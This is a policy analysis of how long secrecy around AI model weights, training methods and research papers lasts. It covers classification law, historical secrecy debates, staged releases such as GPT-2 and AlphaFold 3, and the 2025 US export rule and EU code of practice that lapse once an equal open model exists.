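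The boundary is less clear for companies that work with the government. A contractor or grant recipient that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. To be classified, the information must still meet the order's test of government ownership or control. When a company voluntarily tells an agency about a flaw its model has found, the agency can classify its own analysis of the flaw, but the company's finding does not become government information just because an official has read it.

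The Invention Secrecy Act covers private work only when someone applies for a patent. An application for a new training method or chip design could lead to a secrecy order. The Act is poorly suited to weights, because companies protect them by keeping them on their servers rather than by patenting them. Many algorithmic insights also go unpatented, because an application would eventually reveal them to competitors. If a researcher posts a method online without seeking a patent, the government has no application to act on.

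The Atomic Energy Act reaches further into private work than the other secrecy rules, but it covers the narrowest subject. It does not apply to a model that is dangerous because it can hack computers. If a company's model produced a workable new nuclear weapon design, the government could argue that the design was Restricted Data from the start. It is less clear how the Act would treat the weights, which might let the model produce the design without containing the design in readable form.

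For most closed models, these laws neither require secrecy nor limit how long it can last. The developer can keep the weights secret for as long as it likes, and a government that wants to delay their release has to use other powers or persuade the developer.

### Sharing the government's own AI code

For ordinary software, however, federal agencies have a duty to share. The SHARE IT Act, which became law in December 2024, requires them to make code they develop or pay someone else to develop available to other agencies. Congress wanted to stop the government from paying repeatedly for the same software. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, extends this approach to AI, directing agencies to share and reuse models and data as well as code.

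Both the Act and the memorandum have security exceptions. The Act exempts classified code, code written mainly for national security systems, and code from the intelligence agencies. The memorandum lets agencies withhold AI code where the law restricts sharing or where sharing would endanger national security, privacy or the agency's own systems. The Act covers sharing within government, so an agency can comply with it without releasing anything to the public.

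These exceptions depend on the kind of code or the risk it poses, not on a period of time. When an agency classifies a model, an official has to set an end date. But the rules on classification don't apply when the agency decides that an unclassified model is too risky to share, so it may never have to look at that decision again.

### The 1970 Task Force on Secrecy

Nearly 40 years before Obama's order, the Defense Science Board (1970), a group of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, argued for much shorter periods of secrecy. Its Task Force on Secrecy had nine members under the physicist Frederick Seitz. One of them was Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, so the group was not hostile to weapons research.

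At the time, much of the Pentagon's top-secret technical information dropped to "secret" after three years, to "confidential" after another three, and became unclassified six years after that. The Task Force considered 12 years much too long for most technical subjects. It wanted whoever classified a document to justify the decision in writing and set a date for automatic declassification, generally one to five years away. Officials would need clear evidence that circumstances had changed to extend the period. The Task Force thought that classifying fewer subjects for shorter periods could reduce the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%, and that officials would then protect the remainder better.

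The limits rest on an estimate of how long secrets last. The Task Force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised the Pentagon not to rely on vital information staying secret for more than one year. A rival will presumably try hardest to get the most important secrets, whether by spying or by doing the research itself, so those can be expected to last the shortest time.

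The one-year and five-year figures are judgements by well-informed people rather than measurements, and the evidence for them was a handful of historical cases. The Soviet Union quickly learned about America's wartime nuclear work despite the strictest secrecy, and elaborate American and Soviet precautions did not long delay British or Chinese development of hydrogen weapons. Officials and journalists also frequently disclosed classified information. This evidence does not yield an average of five years. The Task Force introduced that figure with the words "one may guess", and elsewhere in its report called it unlikely that classified information would stay secure for five years.

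The Task Force also argued that secrecy harmed the United States itself, because classification often kept information from American researchers and allies more effectively than from opponents. It pointed out that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that work on civilian reactors sped up after declassification in the 1950s. It also doubted that transistors would have developed as well in secret. These examples are plausible, but other things also changed in those years, and the Task Force did not try to separate their effects.

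It therefore wanted to leave basic research and most early development open. Secrecy was most useful later, when a weapon was approaching production and the valuable information lay in detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques. An opponent who knew the general principle might still need a long time to work those out. Once the armed forces had deployed the weapon and many people knew about it, officials could often relax the secrecy.

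Unrepaired weaknesses were an important exception. The Task Force thought it essential to restrict information about major flaws in working systems, particularly before a remedy was complete, but warned that secrecy must not stop people from recognising or fixing the problem. Military plans were another exception and could stay secret while they were in effect. In both cases, it is sensible to end secrecy when the flaw is repaired or the plan is no longer in effect, and a calendar date is only a rough substitute.

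Some of the Task Force's reasoning applies to AI. A finished model's weights are a little like production drawings, since they hold the result of expensive work that a rival would otherwise have to repeat. But research becomes a product much faster in AI than in missile building, and a company with enough computing power can use a leaked training method almost at once. This makes the Task Force's case for open research weaker for the most valuable algorithmic insights than it was for 1960s physics. Its one-year figure applies better, because open models usually catch up within months, and developers often could not count on even a year's lead.

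No president adopted a general limit of one to five years. In 1972, President Nixon shortened the standard schedule for top-secret material from 12 years to about ten, with exemptions that could last 30. President Carter came closest in 1978, when he made six years the normal maximum. President Reagan abandoned that limit in 1982 and let officials keep information classified for as long as national security required. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* traces the presidential orders from 1940 to President Clinton's in 1995. Clinton's order introduced the ten-year default and the 25-year automatic declassification that Obama kept.

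The current system resembles the Task Force's proposal in other ways. Officials set an end date when they classify information, must meet a standard to extend it, and may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the 1970 report, because successive presidents had their own reasons for changing the rules.

### The declining half-life of secrets

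Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on President Obama's review group on surveillance, argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 or 50 years were now coming out much sooner. He borrowed the term from physics, where a half-life is the time it takes half of a radioactive sample to decay. He asked readers to consider a world in which important secrets lasted only months or a few years.

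In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, a preview of the paper on Just Security, Swire gave three reasons secrets now come out sooner. First, computing makes secrets easier to spread and piece together. A leaker no longer needs a newspaper willing to print the documents, and amateurs can track spy satellites by pooling their observations. The second reason is the outlook of the people who run the systems. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA files in 2013, a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company thought more than 90% of its employees would. Third, the agencies now break into networks and devices that ordinary people also use, where targets can detect the intrusions and many more companies are involved.

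The second cause probably applies most directly to AI companies, because they recruit from the same pool of engineers, who move between employers and talk to friends at rival firms. The third is mostly about spying and is less relevant to model weights.

Swire and the Task Force also worried about different kinds of exposure. The Task Force mainly feared that a rival state would learn a technical secret, perhaps without anyone else noticing. Swire was writing about secrets that become public and embarrass the government, so he advised officials to ask beforehand how a programme would look on a newspaper's front page. A rival could have a stolen model for years before the theft became public, which would be the harm the Task Force feared but not the one Swire described.

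Swire's evidence is mostly prominent breaches, such as the theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the US government, and he gave no measured half-life. Measuring one would be difficult because researchers can count the secrets that have come out but not the ones that are still safe.

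## Developers' own delays: GPT-2, AlphaFold 3 and superseded models

AI companies also delay releases when no law requires it. The company decides what to hold back and for how long, and can change its mind at any time. It may want to prevent misuse, protect a product, or both, and outsiders usually have to infer its reasons from the terms it sets.

### GPT-2: four steps in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, which was impressive at the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company withheld the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate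 others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI published a paper on the method behind GPT-2, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It kept back the training data, the training code and the full weights. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Three of the announcement's seven authors later helped found Anthropic, which in 2026 gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview.

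OpenAI's only promise in February was to discuss its strategy publicly again after six months. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the unreleased ones with selected researchers. The credibility scores in the table come from a Cornell University survey that asked people to rate text from the three larger versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Time since announcement | Credibility score (out of 10) |
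|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none | not given |
| May | 355 million | 3 months | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6 months | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 9 months | 6.91 |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much a human had to help, and whether anyone was already misusing the small version. It also considered how soon others were likely to publish something equivalent. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding that version would achieve little.

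Four universities and institutes then studied the larger models. Cornell studied how readily people believe machine-written text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, the University of Oregon at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin at whether software could detect the output. In August, OpenAI published the promised follow-up along with the 774-million-parameter version. It planned to release the full model in a few months but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the new version, could change that. It did not say how much misuse would change the plan.

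Some of the results were worrying. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working detection system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

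OpenAI released the full model in November anyway. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version released in August. Credibility scores rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter version to the August one, but by only 0.19 from there to the full model, so by this measure OpenAI had already released most of the capability it was worried about.

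### Outside copies of GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. For a while, other developers followed OpenAI's example. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model. This influence on developers over whom OpenAI had no authority may have been the delay's most notable effect.

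Despite this restraint, a comparable model became public the same month. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter model and put the weights online. They adapted Grover's published code and collected web pages in much the same way as OpenAI. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most test texts, their model predicted the next word about as well as GPT-2.

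The Brown group argued that OpenAI's strategy only made sense if the model was hard to reproduce, and that it wasn't. They also thought publication would help defenders, because models that generate text were then the best tools for detecting generated text. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes another attempt from the same year as *OpenGPT-2*. The software for Google's AI chips was badly documented, and its author had to work out much of it by trial and error. The obstacles were mostly practical, and a patient person could overcome them.

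Anyone who wanted a model of roughly GPT-2's size and quality therefore had to wait about six months, not nine. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, but it kept to its plan, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

### Whether the GPT-2 delay prevented harm

There is little evidence that the delay prevented misuse. When OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, the 774-million-parameter version and the Brown model had both been public for more than two months. If GPT-2 had been very dangerous, some harm should have shown up in that time. GPT-2 was probably less useful to propagandists and spammers than OpenAI had feared. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI noted that it could not see every threat, and detectors miss some machine-written propaganda.

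The decision to delay could still have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew in February. The delay allowed time for the partner studies, which gave OpenAI better grounds for the later releases. But the studies did little to protect people from fake text. Detection was still too unreliable in November, and OpenAI expected it to get harder as models grew. In the terms used for later models, the hazard life had not ended. OpenAI stopped waiting because the hazard looked small and others could reproduce the model.

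OpenAI's safety motive seems to have been genuine, since it was not selling GPT-2 and would have lost little if a rival had copied it. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers thought the delay a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Withholding a model as dangerous also draws attention to it, even if the company's concern is sincere.

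OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, through a paid service in 2020 and kept the weights private. Since then, the company has mostly had both safety and commercial reasons to keep weights closed, which makes it harder to tell how much each one matters.

Copying a leading model has also become much more expensive. Two students could match GPT-2 in six months with borrowed computing power, while the open models that now trail the leading models by a similar time come from companies with large budgets. Fewer groups can now end a developer's delay early, but any one of them can still do so by publishing its model's weights.

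A staged release can also fail much faster than OpenAI's did. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, first let people use the model through a hosted service. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Twelve days is too short for most serious research on a system's social effects, which takes weeks, months or sometimes years, according to the same paper. The paper also notes that staged releases have no standard length.

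### AlphaFold 3: code after six months, with conditions

AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins together with the DNA, RNA and other molecules they attach to, which is useful for designing drugs. The journal Nature published the paper describing it in May 2024 without the code or the weights, although DeepMind had made AlphaFold 2's code openly available. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a DeepMind website, and only for non-commercial work.

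Many researchers objected within hours. The trade magazine GEN quotes Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who complained that scientists could neither test nor reproduce the paper's claims. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for Nature and had not received the code despite repeated requests. The delay therefore weakened the checks on the paper both before and after publication.

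DeepMind soon promised to release the code within half a year, and it did so in November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, according to *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* (Callaway, 2024), a Nature news item that Human Progress excerpted. Only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, on request. Anyone else who wanted to run the program on their own machines would have had to retrain it, which takes a lot of computing power.

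Academics waited about six months for AlphaFold 3's code and weights. Neither was licensed for commercial use, so drug companies' wait had no end date. This suggests that the restriction was mainly commercial. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs, and DeepMind had said at first that the website balanced research access against its commercial interests.

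Some people, mostly outside DeepMind, also cited safety as a reason for withholding the code. An opinion piece published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology says that Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity and ethical concerns explained the missing code, but that DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason. Requiring scientists to request the weights could have some safety value, since DeepMind can turn down suspicious applicants. But a rule that admits any approved academic and excludes ordinary drug companies is a poor way to screen out dangerous users.

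By the time DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance and the American start-up Chai Discovery had each released a similar model based on the method in DeepMind's paper. Most of these models also restricted commercial use. Later in November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which companies could use freely and which its developers found about as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

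DeepMind had withheld the files but published the idea, which was enough for capable groups to build their own models. The restriction still affected laboratories that couldn't train one themselves. There is no public evidence that it stopped anyone from doing harm, and since DeepMind did not name a specific danger, it is hard to say what would count as evidence. The drawbacks are easier to identify. A reviewer could not examine the program, and scientists could not check it properly for half a year.

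### Older Grok models and a promise that slipped

A company can also wait until it has a better model and then publish the old one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done this with two of its Grok models and promised to do it with a third.

| Model | First available to users | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
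| Grok 3 | February 2025 | not by early December 2026 | more than 21 months so far |

xAI released Grok-1 under a licence that allows almost any use, less than two weeks before announcing the model's successor. Grok-2's terms were stricter. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that research and non-commercial use were free, but that nobody could use the model to develop or train other large AI models. That condition protects xAI from competitors but does little to stop criminals, who would ignore it.

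When xAI published the weights of Grok-2, which Musk called Grok 2.5, he wrote that Grok 3 would become open source "in about 6 months" (The Daily Star, *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, 2025), or around late February 2026. Earlier that month, he answered "Yes" when someone on X asked whether Grok 3 would be openly available (TechBriefly, 2026). In July, Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* described users complaining about the delay, and in early December xAI's public model collections still included Grok-1 and Grok-2 but not Grok 3.

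xAI can publish quickly when it wants to. In July 2026, a researcher reported that its coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading users' entire code repositories to the company's servers. Two days later, xAI responded to the criticism by publishing the tool's source code, so that people could inspect it. Nobody outside the company had similar leverage over Grok 3. Musk's promise was a post on social media, with no contract behind it and no penalty for missing the date.

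Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on schedule on 27 July 2026, 11 days after opening the model to users, according to the Russian-language article *Китайский ИИ ценой втрое ниже топовых конкурентов вышел в открытый доступ* (2026). In October, Meta published the weights of an older model, Muse Spark, according to Reuters' *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Companies therefore still publish the weights of older models, but how long they wait depends on their business plans.

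The year-long delay in publishing Grok-2's weights probably prevented no harm, and publishing them in 2025 probably added little danger. Anyone who wanted a model of about that quality could already download Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released the month before Grok-2. Few people could have run Grok-2 at home anyway. According to xAI's *Grok 2* download page, the files total about 500 gigabytes and the model needs eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each.

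Grok 3 is probably no more dangerous now than before. Open models matched GPT-5, a later closed model, in the spring of 2026, so keeping Grok 3 closed after that mainly prevented researchers from studying it. Keeping it closed might also protect xAI's methods from rivals, though most of those methods are probably out of date after nearly two years.

The usual rule of releasing a model once it is superseded would be riskier for a company at the frontier, because a model can remain dangerous long after its commercial life ends. If no open model were as capable yet, publishing the weights would give attackers something new. The rule did no harm with Grok-1 and Grok-2 because neither was far ahead of the models people could already download.

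### Holding back research papers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding some papers on generative AI for six months before publication. It did so largely to keep rivals from immediately benefiting from research it considered strategic. With AlphaFold 3, by contrast, DeepMind had published the method and withheld the code and model weights.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had earlier given a different reason for publishing less. In an interview cited by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, he suggested that the AI industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. He compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published research on making models more capable, because it did not want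 to speed up AI progress, though the policy also helps it commercially.

Which papers a company holds back, and what ends the delay, can help show whether it is worried about misuse or competitors. If it is worried about misuse, it would hold back dangerous papers even if they had no commercial value, and would want to know whether the danger had passed before publishing. Concern about competitors would lead it to hold back valuable papers, even harmless ones, and it might reasonably choose a fixed period in which to build a lead. A standard six-month wait for strategic papers better fits a concern about competitors. The wait wasn't mainly designed to prevent harm, and there is no public evidence that it did.

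Wasil and colleagues propose a procedure for papers withheld for safety. Researchers would answer a set of questions about catastrophic risks before publishing, and a board that includes safety and security staff would review difficult cases. Papers the board held back would go into a private repository that recorded the date, and the company could release them later. The recorded date could also help researchers show that they had made a discovery first, which matters to their careers. The repository would not by itself set an end date for secrecy, so the board would still need a reason to review old papers again.

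### Why methods are harder to hold than weights

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and give most employees no way to copy them, but it cannot do the same with a training method. Securing a method in one place leaves it exposed in others because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, it may exist at once as code on several computers, in internal documents and in the heads of everyone who worked on it.

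How hard an insight is to protect depends on more than its length. An idea that many engineers need for their work can leak through more people. Some methods can also be seen in the finished product. For example, once a company sells a model that visibly works through a problem before answering, competitors know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it. Delaying the paper does little to prevent this. A subtle change in training may leave no trace in the product, so it can stay secret for longer.

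The most valuable ideas are not always the hardest to steal. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough to explain in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model using people's judgements of its answers. Someone who learned the technique before it was published could have used it to improve every later model they trained.

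Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the advantage from a six-month hold. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who missed every improvement for six months would need about 1.7 times as much computing power to keep up. The typical advantage is smaller because one company's hold covers only some of those improvements and rivals discover others themselves. A single breakthrough could give a much larger advantage than the average.

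Delaying publication also protects a method only from people who would have learned it from the paper. Someone who hires one of its inventors may not need to wait. To reduce that risk, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, giving each employee access only to the parts of the work they need. They describe five levels of protection, based partly on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. The first two are close to ordinary good security practice. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-style background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company might need the government's help to reach those levels.

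Those measures would also slow the company's own research, because people who can't discuss their work take longer to find mistakes and combine ideas. A company that wants only a six-month lead has little reason to accept that slowdown. It has a much better reason if it believes a method could help someone cause a catastrophe, but six months would then be an odd length of time to choose.

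## Rules that lapse when an equal model is public

A restriction on a model can also lapse once an open-weight model, which anyone can download, is as good, so nobody has to guess beforehand how long that will take. The US government wrote such a rule for closed model weights in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later, before any company had to comply. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for AI developers contains a simpler version.

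### The 2025 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the technology that companies need a licence to export. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. According to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

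The new classification, 4E091, covered closed models that took at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations to train. Under the rule, the estimate for a simple network is six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of training text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. The bureau chose this threshold because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little.

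The total included later training and, in some cases, the training of other models. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train that closed model. Without this rule, a company could have used a controlled model to train a smaller one and exported the smaller one freely.

The bureau planned to refuse most licences. The main exception was for companies based in the United States or 18 allied places, such as Japan and Germany, if they stored the weights securely. AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes the storage conditions. For example, if someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions. Customers in other countries could still use a controlled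 model through an online service.

### Exemptions for open and weaker models

The rule did not cover published weights. The bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for now, because small research groups can study these models and small companies can build products on them. Few people lose anything when a closed model's weights are restricted, since only the developer, its partners and anyone who stole them could have used them.

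Oddly, this meant that a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them online for everybody. The storage conditions even stated that they did not prevent intentional publication. The bureau could probably accept this because the companies with the strongest models were keeping them closed, and it knew of no open model that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

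A second exemption made the control lapse. The bureau did not want to restrict closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. But the rule did not compare the two models directly. It worked in three steps:

1. Find the most advanced open model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
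3. Exempt every closed model that took fewer operations than that.

The threshold was therefore the higher of 10²⁶ and the estimate from the second step. The estimate could rise as open models improved, but it was not supposed to fall when somebody found a way to train with less compute. This gave exporters some certainty that an exempt model would stay exempt. A company could classify its own model using guidance from the bureau, or any technical opinions that the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had published. It could also ask the bureau to decide.

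Under the rule, a model made by training an open model further, which is called fine-tuning, also stayed exempt if the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the estimate from the second step, whichever was higher. (The bureau's explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the control list entry has 2.5 × 10²⁵.) Without a limit, a company could have started from a weak open model, done nearly all the training itself, and kept the much stronger result outside the controls.

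### A worked example

Suppose a company releases a closed model, A, in January, after training it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Matching the best open model would then take 1.5 × 10²⁶, so A is above the threshold and the company needs a licence to export its weights. In August, another developer publishes a stronger open model, which would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match. A is now below the threshold, so the company can export its weights without this licence, though sanctions and other export rules may still apply. The control has lasted seven months, but nobody chose that length in advance. The limit on fine-tuning also rises, from 3.75 × 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶.

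In October, somebody publishes a training method that halves the computing needed. Matching the open model would now take 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold stays at 4 × 10²⁶. Two more closed models, B and C, come out in December. B's developer uses the new method, while C's developer wastes much of its computing power.

| Closed model | Operations used in training | Ability compared with the best open model | Status in December |
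|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ | weaker | exempt |
| B | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | stronger | exempt |
| C | 5 × 10²⁶ | weaker | controlled |

Only A is treated as the bureau intended. B is stronger than any model the public can download, but its developer can export it without a licence. C is weaker than a model the public can download, but still needs a licence.

Open models that need little computing to train would have caused another problem. If a developer published a very good open model and an efficient method for training it, the estimated computing needed to match it would be low. The threshold might hardly move, and older closed models could remain controlled long after the public had something better.

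### Why the government withdrew the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives three reasons: the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal rescission and a later replacement.

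None of these reasons concerns how the control on weights would have ended. Much of the rule dealt with exports of AI chips, and the complaint about second-tier countries applies mainly to that part. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence against ending a restriction once an equal model is public. There is no evidence for it either, because no closed model was ever released from control this way. When the government imposed export controls on AI models in June 2026, it applied them to named models.

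### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and independent experts wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) to help developers meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

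That chapter requires signatories to protect the weights of their most advanced models against theft. They have to plan for dishonest insiders and for outside groups about as capable as ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to €1 million.

The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it has already withdrawn the model from sale. This is sensible because a company might otherwise neglect old weights that no longer earn it anything but are still dangerous.

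A model is exempt, however, if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. Matching an open model is not enough. Each comparison is between one version of the developer's model and one version of an open model, so a developer can't combine one open model's skill at hacking with another's knowledge of biology to claim that the public already has everything its own model can do.

| | US export rule | EU code |
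|---|---|---|
| Duty on the developer | get a licence before exporting the weights | protect the weights against theft |
| What decides whether a weaker model is exempt | operations used in training | capabilities |
| Who makes the comparison | the exporter, using official guidance, or the bureau | not specified |
| Effect of publishing the weights | the control ends | the duty ends |

Comparing capabilities avoids the mistakes with models B and C. But the code sets no benchmark for this exemption, and it is unclear whether a closed model qualifies if it is weaker than an open one in general but better at one dangerous task. "Inferior" could mean worse on average or worse at everything that matters. The developer will probably decide first which reading applies, and it has a financial reason to choose the easier one, though the EU's AI Office can check whether signatories comply.

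The code has a separate, more careful comparison for deciding when a developer can do less testing for a particular risk. The developer's model must be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on tests of both general ability and the specific dangerous ability. The developer must also allow for uncertainty in the measurements and have no other good reason to think the new model is riskier. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

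The reference model's own risks must also be acceptable, whereas any downloadable model can trigger the exemption from protecting weights. That difference makes sense, because a very dangerous open model gives a developer no reassurance about its own model but leaves little point in guarding a weaker one. The exemption would still be better if it included the other parts of the test, especially the separate check on dangerous abilities.

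### Is comparison a good way to end a restriction?

The time open models take to catch up varies so much that any fixed period will often be wrong. A six-month limit would have ended protection for GPT-4 about eight months before an open model matched it, but would have kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet restricted after Llama 3.1-405B had caught up. A rule that lapses when an equal model is public could have handled both cases. Such a rule also prevents routine renewals from extending a restriction for decades, as happens with secrecy orders on patents.

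One drawback is that a single developer can end protection for all the others, even from a country that the US and the EU have no power over. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a "ratchet effect" in the US rule, in which each better open model exempts more closed ones.

In one sense this is how the rule was meant to work, since there is little point in guarding what attackers can get elsewhere. The ratchet is a serious problem only if the two models are not really equal. Developers can tune an open model to score well on public benchmarks, and a closed model's weights might be abroad before anyone notices that the open model is weaker. The bureau also went too far in assuming that nobody would want a weaker closed model, because a rival could study its weights to learn how the developer trained it. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent that, so this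 risk does not justify keeping a public restriction for long.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a weaker part of the US design. The bureau called it a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. NTIA's *Recommendations*, part of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, warns that better training methods and model designs gradually make any numerical threshold outdated. It cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. That example is stronger evidence against using a model's size as the measure than against using its training compute, because a developer can train a small model for longer.

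Specialised models are stronger evidence against both measures. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only a few hundred million parameters, and people can make deepfake videos on a personal computer. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss these tools. It also doesn't count the computing a model uses while answering, which can greatly affect its performance on hard problems.

Compute does have one practical advantage, which is that developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, so they can know early whether a rule will apply to them. The NTIA accepts compute figures as a first step for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Using compute to choose which models to test seems right, but a government should decide which ones to release from control based on the test results.

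Even a direct test of ability can mislead if it measures only general ability. A closed model could fall behind the best open one on average while remaining much better at finding software flaws, and a rule based on the average would end its protection. Old benchmarks make this mistake more likely because they can fail to show a large difference in ability, as they did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

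When a rule lapses also depends on which hacking test it uses. GLM-5.3 came close enough to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench that a rule based on that benchmark might have lapsed in August 2026. A rule that also required an open model to do as well in long attacks on simulated networks would probably still be in force.

The natural remedy is to compare models separately for each danger and end a restriction only when an open model matches the closed one on the ability that justified it. This requires good tests for every such ability and people qualified to run them. Some of the tests may have to stay secret, which would make it hard for outsiders to check the results.

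### Monitoring instead of restricting

NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, another part of the 2024 report, weighs three options: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The NTIA preferred the second. Restrictions could keep dangerous models from criminals and hostile states, but they would also hinder research into making models safer, and might push talent and investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing similar models, the risk would remain. A hands-off policy would burden developers least, but would leave the government less able to understand new dangers or respond to them.

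In 2024 the agency chose monitoring over restrictions because it had too little evidence of marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what already exists. It did not rule out restrictions later. It wanted the government to list specific risks, choose warning signs for each and decide in advance what level would prompt a response. The response would not have to be a ban on publishing weights. For instance, if a model could help people make a dangerous object, it might be better to restrict the physical materials.

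Like an expiry rule, the NTIA's approach depends on comparing open and closed models. Under the export rule, an open model's arrival would have ended a restriction, whereas the NTIA wanted officials to act before then, while restrictions could still work. It called the time open models take to catch up the "policymaking runway", and proposed testing closed models to see what open ones would soon be able to do.

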